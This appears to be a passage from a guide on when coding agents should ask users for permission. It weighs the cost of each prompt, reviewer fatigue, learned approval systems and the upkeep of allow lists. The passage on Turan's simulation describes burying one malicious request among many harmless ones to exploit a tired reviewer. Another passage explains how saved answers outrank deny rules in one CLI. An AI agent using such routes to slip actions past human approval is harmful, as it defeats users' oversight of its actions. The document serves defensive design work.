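### What a prompt is worth

Let *c* be the cost of one prompt, *p* the chance that the action is harmful, and *d* the chance that the user catches a harmful action when asked. Let *L* be the loss from a harmful action, and *u* the share of that loss that reporting allows somebody to undo. Without a prompt, the action costs an average of *p* × *L* × (1 − *u*). A prompt prevents the share *d* of this, so it is worth its cost only if

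*p* × *d* × *L* × (1 − *u*) > *c*

The table gives two examples. All the numbers are illustrative except *d*, the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, which was 13.6 per cent. A prompt costs $0.25, or ten seconds of a programmer's time at $90 an hour.

| | Run the code formatter | Overwrite shared history |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, *p* | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
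| Loss, *L* | $200 | $20,000 |
| Share that can be undone, *u* | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Value of the prompt | about $0.0001 | about $10.90 |
| Decision | exempt | ask |

The formatter prompt costs about 1,800 times as much as it saves. The prompt about shared history saves more than 40 times its cost.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives a simpler rule, under which an agent should hand a decision to a person when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of the person's time divided by the cost of an error. This is the same test with *d* = 1 and *u* = 0, so it assumes that the person catches every mistake and that nobody can undo one. For the formatter, this rule would require a prompt if more than one run in 800 did harm. With the values in the table, the threshold is about one run in five.

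Both versions use averages, which can hide a loss that the user could not survive. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a separate limit on the chance of an unacceptably large loss. A small company that would close if it lost its customer database could use this limit to keep a command off the list even if the average loss looked small.

### When the chance of harm is uncertain

Nobody knows *p* precisely, but the test can show how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the decision. The prompt breaks even when *p* equals *c* / (*d* × *L* × (1 − *u*)). This threshold is about 18 per cent for the formatter and one in 8,700 for overwriting shared history, and even a very poor estimate of *p* would not change either decision.

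It is harder to decide whether to pre-approve installing a new package. If a bad package would cost $5,000 and somebody could undo half of that, prompting breaks even when about one new package in 1,400 is harmful. The prompt is worth $0.03 if one in 10,000 is harmful, and $3.40 if one in 100 is. A user who thinks these two rates equally likely should average the two values, which makes the prompt worth about $1.70. Nearly all of that average comes from the higher rate, so uncertainty about *p* is often a reason to ask.

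A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because an action that has run *n* times without harm could still plausibly have a true harm rate as high as about 3/*n*, a statistical shortcut known as the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the formatter's rate could be 1 per cent, which is still far below its break-even point. For overwriting shared history, a team would need about 26,000 clean runs before the record alone justified dropping the prompt.

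The value of *d* is also uncertain. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports on 40,000 plays of a game about approving commands. The results suggest a *d* of about 0.67, though the players were probably more alert than programmers in the middle of a job. At 0.67, the prompt about shared history is worth about $53 and the formatter prompt is still worth less than a tenth of a cent, so neither decision changes. The break-even point for the package falls to about one in 6,700.

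### When users catch very little

A prompt is worth less as *d* falls. If users caught fewer than 0.3 per cent of harmful overwrites, even the prompt about shared history would not be worth $0.25. That result would not justify letting the agent overwrite history freely, because the test only compares asking with not asking, and the overwrite is equally dangerous either way.

In the example, each overwrite carries an expected loss of $80. A prompt with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent reduces this to about $69. An automated reviewer that caught 89 per cent, as Anthropic's did in the same experiment, would reduce it to about $9, although it would probably miss more in ordinary work, where the danger is less obvious. A deny rule would prevent the whole loss, but the user would have to do the occasional overwrite by hand. A low *d* is therefore a reason to find a better reviewer or refuse the action.

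Each prompt may also make the user less attentive to later ones. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt if the decline was steady. If the session later includes one overwrite of shared history, that quarter-point drop adds about $0.20 to the expected loss, raising the cost of an early formatter prompt from about $0.25 to about $0.45.

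### How much one reviewer can handle

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, published in June 2026, puts this loss of attention into a formula. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action after ℓ reviews is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and one in five from the 65th onwards.

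Turan varied the capacity, *C*, and looked for the share of actions the program should ask about to let the fewest dangerous ones through. Increasing *C* from 10 to 50 raised that share only from 64 to 72 per cent, but cut the share of dangerous actions that got through from 56 to 22 per cent. In this model, the reviewer's stamina matters more than fine-tuning the list.

The simulation also suggests that an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. When the program asked for approval of 88 per cent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless requests. When it asked for approval of 26 per cent, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless requests.

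Turan personally labelled the 125 actions in the simulation: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The set includes 54 ambiguous actions, such as installing a package, and 23 disguised attacks, such as an encoded deletion command. Turan set the penalty for an unnecessary prompt at 1, for letting through an action that needed approval at 5, and for letting through one that should be blocked at 50. Before the calculation included fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to ask about almost everything, because the model that scored the risks could not separate the safe actions from the dangerous ones. An ordinary log would contain many more easy cases than this set.

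Three language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, also labelled the 125 actions. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so the reviewers seem to have differed mainly in how much risk they would accept. If people differ in the same way, two colleagues could draw up quite different lists from the same log, so a team needs to settle whose tolerance for risk applies.

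Turan did not test people at work, so a company cannot use the study to determine how many prompts its programmers can handle. Turan proposes a human study to measure that.

### Four ways to add a rule

A user who writes a rule by hand can think about the pattern and test it before relying on it. Many hand-written rules are still far too broad, as Anthropic's figures on `python` rules show.

Choosing "don't ask again" is quicker, but the user decides in the middle of a job. According to Anthropic's documentation, one click in Claude Code may also save up to five rules for a single line of joined commands.

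In some products, a saved answer can also outrank a restriction that the user wrote earlier. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) explains that Google's Gemini CLI ranks each rule by its tier number plus a thousandth of its priority. An answer saved for all future sessions becomes an allow rule with rank 4.950. A deny rule that the user wrote in the same tier with priority 100 has rank 4.100, so the saved answer wins wherever the two overlap. Claude Code and Codex avoid this because a deny rule overrides an allow rule however the user added them.

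The software can also propose rules. OpenAI says Codex may suggest one when it asks to run a command outside the sandbox, and advises users to check the suggested pattern carefully before accepting. Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` bases its proposals on past sessions, so the user can consider the proposals when no task is waiting. The blog post *Annoyed by Claude Code permission prompts?* recommends running it again every few weeks as the user's tools change.

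Some research systems learn from past approvals without asking the user to write or accept a rule. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. The agent adjusts the weights after every decision. In the demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 produce a prompt. Five approvals for a minor file make later prompts about it less likely, while three refusals for a file that other programs depend on make prompts about that file more likely.

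Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. A model acting as judge decided that four changes needed a question for a simulated cautious developer. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written in its instruction file, asked about only two of the four on its own. A simulated permissive developer needed no questions, but Hedwig asked four, while Claude Code asked none. The comparison left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts. It also used one run per setting and made-up approval histories, so it shows that Hedwig can adapt but not that real developers would be safer with it.

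### Fatigue or preference?

Salerno and colleagues argue that people may repeatedly approve actions because of habit, fatigue or a deadline, so learning from approvals may not capture what they want. In their survey, 33.6 per cent of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default.

Hedwig's reliance on approval rates is a serious problem. It relaxes its check on low-risk plans if a user has approved at least 90 per cent of past actions, on the assumption that they prefer fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of prompts on average, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts.

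Suppose one kind of action in 100 is always harmful, the rest are always harmless, and the user always approves the harmless ones. If the user catches 80 per cent of harmful actions, five approvals in a row reduce the chance that the action is harmful from one in 100 to about one in 300,000. If the user catches 13.6 per cent, the same five approvals reduce it only to about one in 200. Even that is optimistic, because someone who approved the first request without reading it will probably do the same with the next four.

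Being careful in other parts of the work does not make a person's approvals much more reliable. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

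The most important safeguard is to exclude actions from learning if a mistake would do serious harm. Hedwig partly does this by letting users set hard limits, such as never writing to a folder of production settings, which the program enforces regardless of past approvals. A program could also let the user answer the prompt now and decide later whether to create a permanent rule, after seeing a list of past commands the rule would have allowed.

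Better evidence than clicks would also help. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews changes and whether later checks passed, but it does not yet account for whether a change is reversible. Shukla and colleagues also suggest giving recent decisions more weight, since preferences change. Turan argues that people should hand over decisions only by consent, one category at a time, and be able to take them back. Hedwig lets a user withdraw its trust in one area of the code without erasing everything else it has learned.

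### Revising the list

A new list should start with exact commands in one project. An action the agent needs only once doesn't need a rule. In Codex, for example, a user who disagrees with the automated reviewer can run `/approve` to select a blocked action for one retry. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the approval covers only that exact action, and that the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse it.

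After a week or two, whoever maintains the list can use the log to find the most frequent prompts, discard any that fail the tests for a routine action, and apply the cost test to the rest. The log should also record how the actions turned out, because an action that was approved 40 times but led to three repairs is a poor candidate for a rule. Few developers seem to work this way, since only 41 of the 203 in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

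The user then compares each proposed rule with past commands. For example, a log might contain 40 runs of `npm run lint`, which checks the code's style, and two runs of `npm run deploy`, which releases the program to customers. Under a rule that allows `npm run` with anything after it, the agent would have released the program twice without asking. A rule that allows only `npm run lint` would avoid the same 40 prompts. In Codex, the `codex execpolicy check` command accepts several rule files at once, so the user can test a new rule together with the existing ones.

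Each rule also needs an expiry date. Codex's documented rule fields do not include one, and a shell approval saved in Claude Code lasts until somebody removes it. A team can write the date in a Codex rule's justification, or keep a separate list like the invented one below, and set a reminder. The periods can be short, because if a useful rule expires too early, someone only has to answer one more prompt and take a moment to renew it.

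| Permission | Why the team added it | Expires | Withdraw early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | 38 prompts in two weeks | 15 February | the tests start using a live database |
| edits in `src` | 52 prompts in two weeks | 15 February | a server starts publishing the folder automatically |
| `npm ci` | 9 prompts in two weeks | 15 December | the agent gains permission to edit the list of packages |
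| `git push origin fix-dates` | 6 prompts during one repair | when the repair is finished | the repository becomes public |

The last column matters because a rule can become dangerous without anyone editing it. For example, `npm test` may be safe to pre-approve until a colleague connects the tests to a live database. Anyone who makes a change like that should check the list at the same time, because the agent may run the tests again long before the rule expires.

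When a report shows harm, the quickest response is to add an ask or deny rule for the command. In Claude Code and Codex, this rule overrides any allow rule. The user can then look for the allow rule that let the action through and for any broader rule that would still permit it. The user has to restart Codex before a rule change takes effect there.

The harm also gives the team better estimates for the cost test. If the formatter damages one tracked file in 300 runs, its estimated *p* rises from 0.0001 to about 0.003. With the other values unchanged, the prompt is still worth less than one cent, so the team should correct the formatter's settings and restore the permission. If the damaged file was the only copy of data worth $20,000, the original estimates of *L* and *u* were wrong too. The prompt is then worth about $9, and the formatter should stay off the list until it can no longer reach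 such files.
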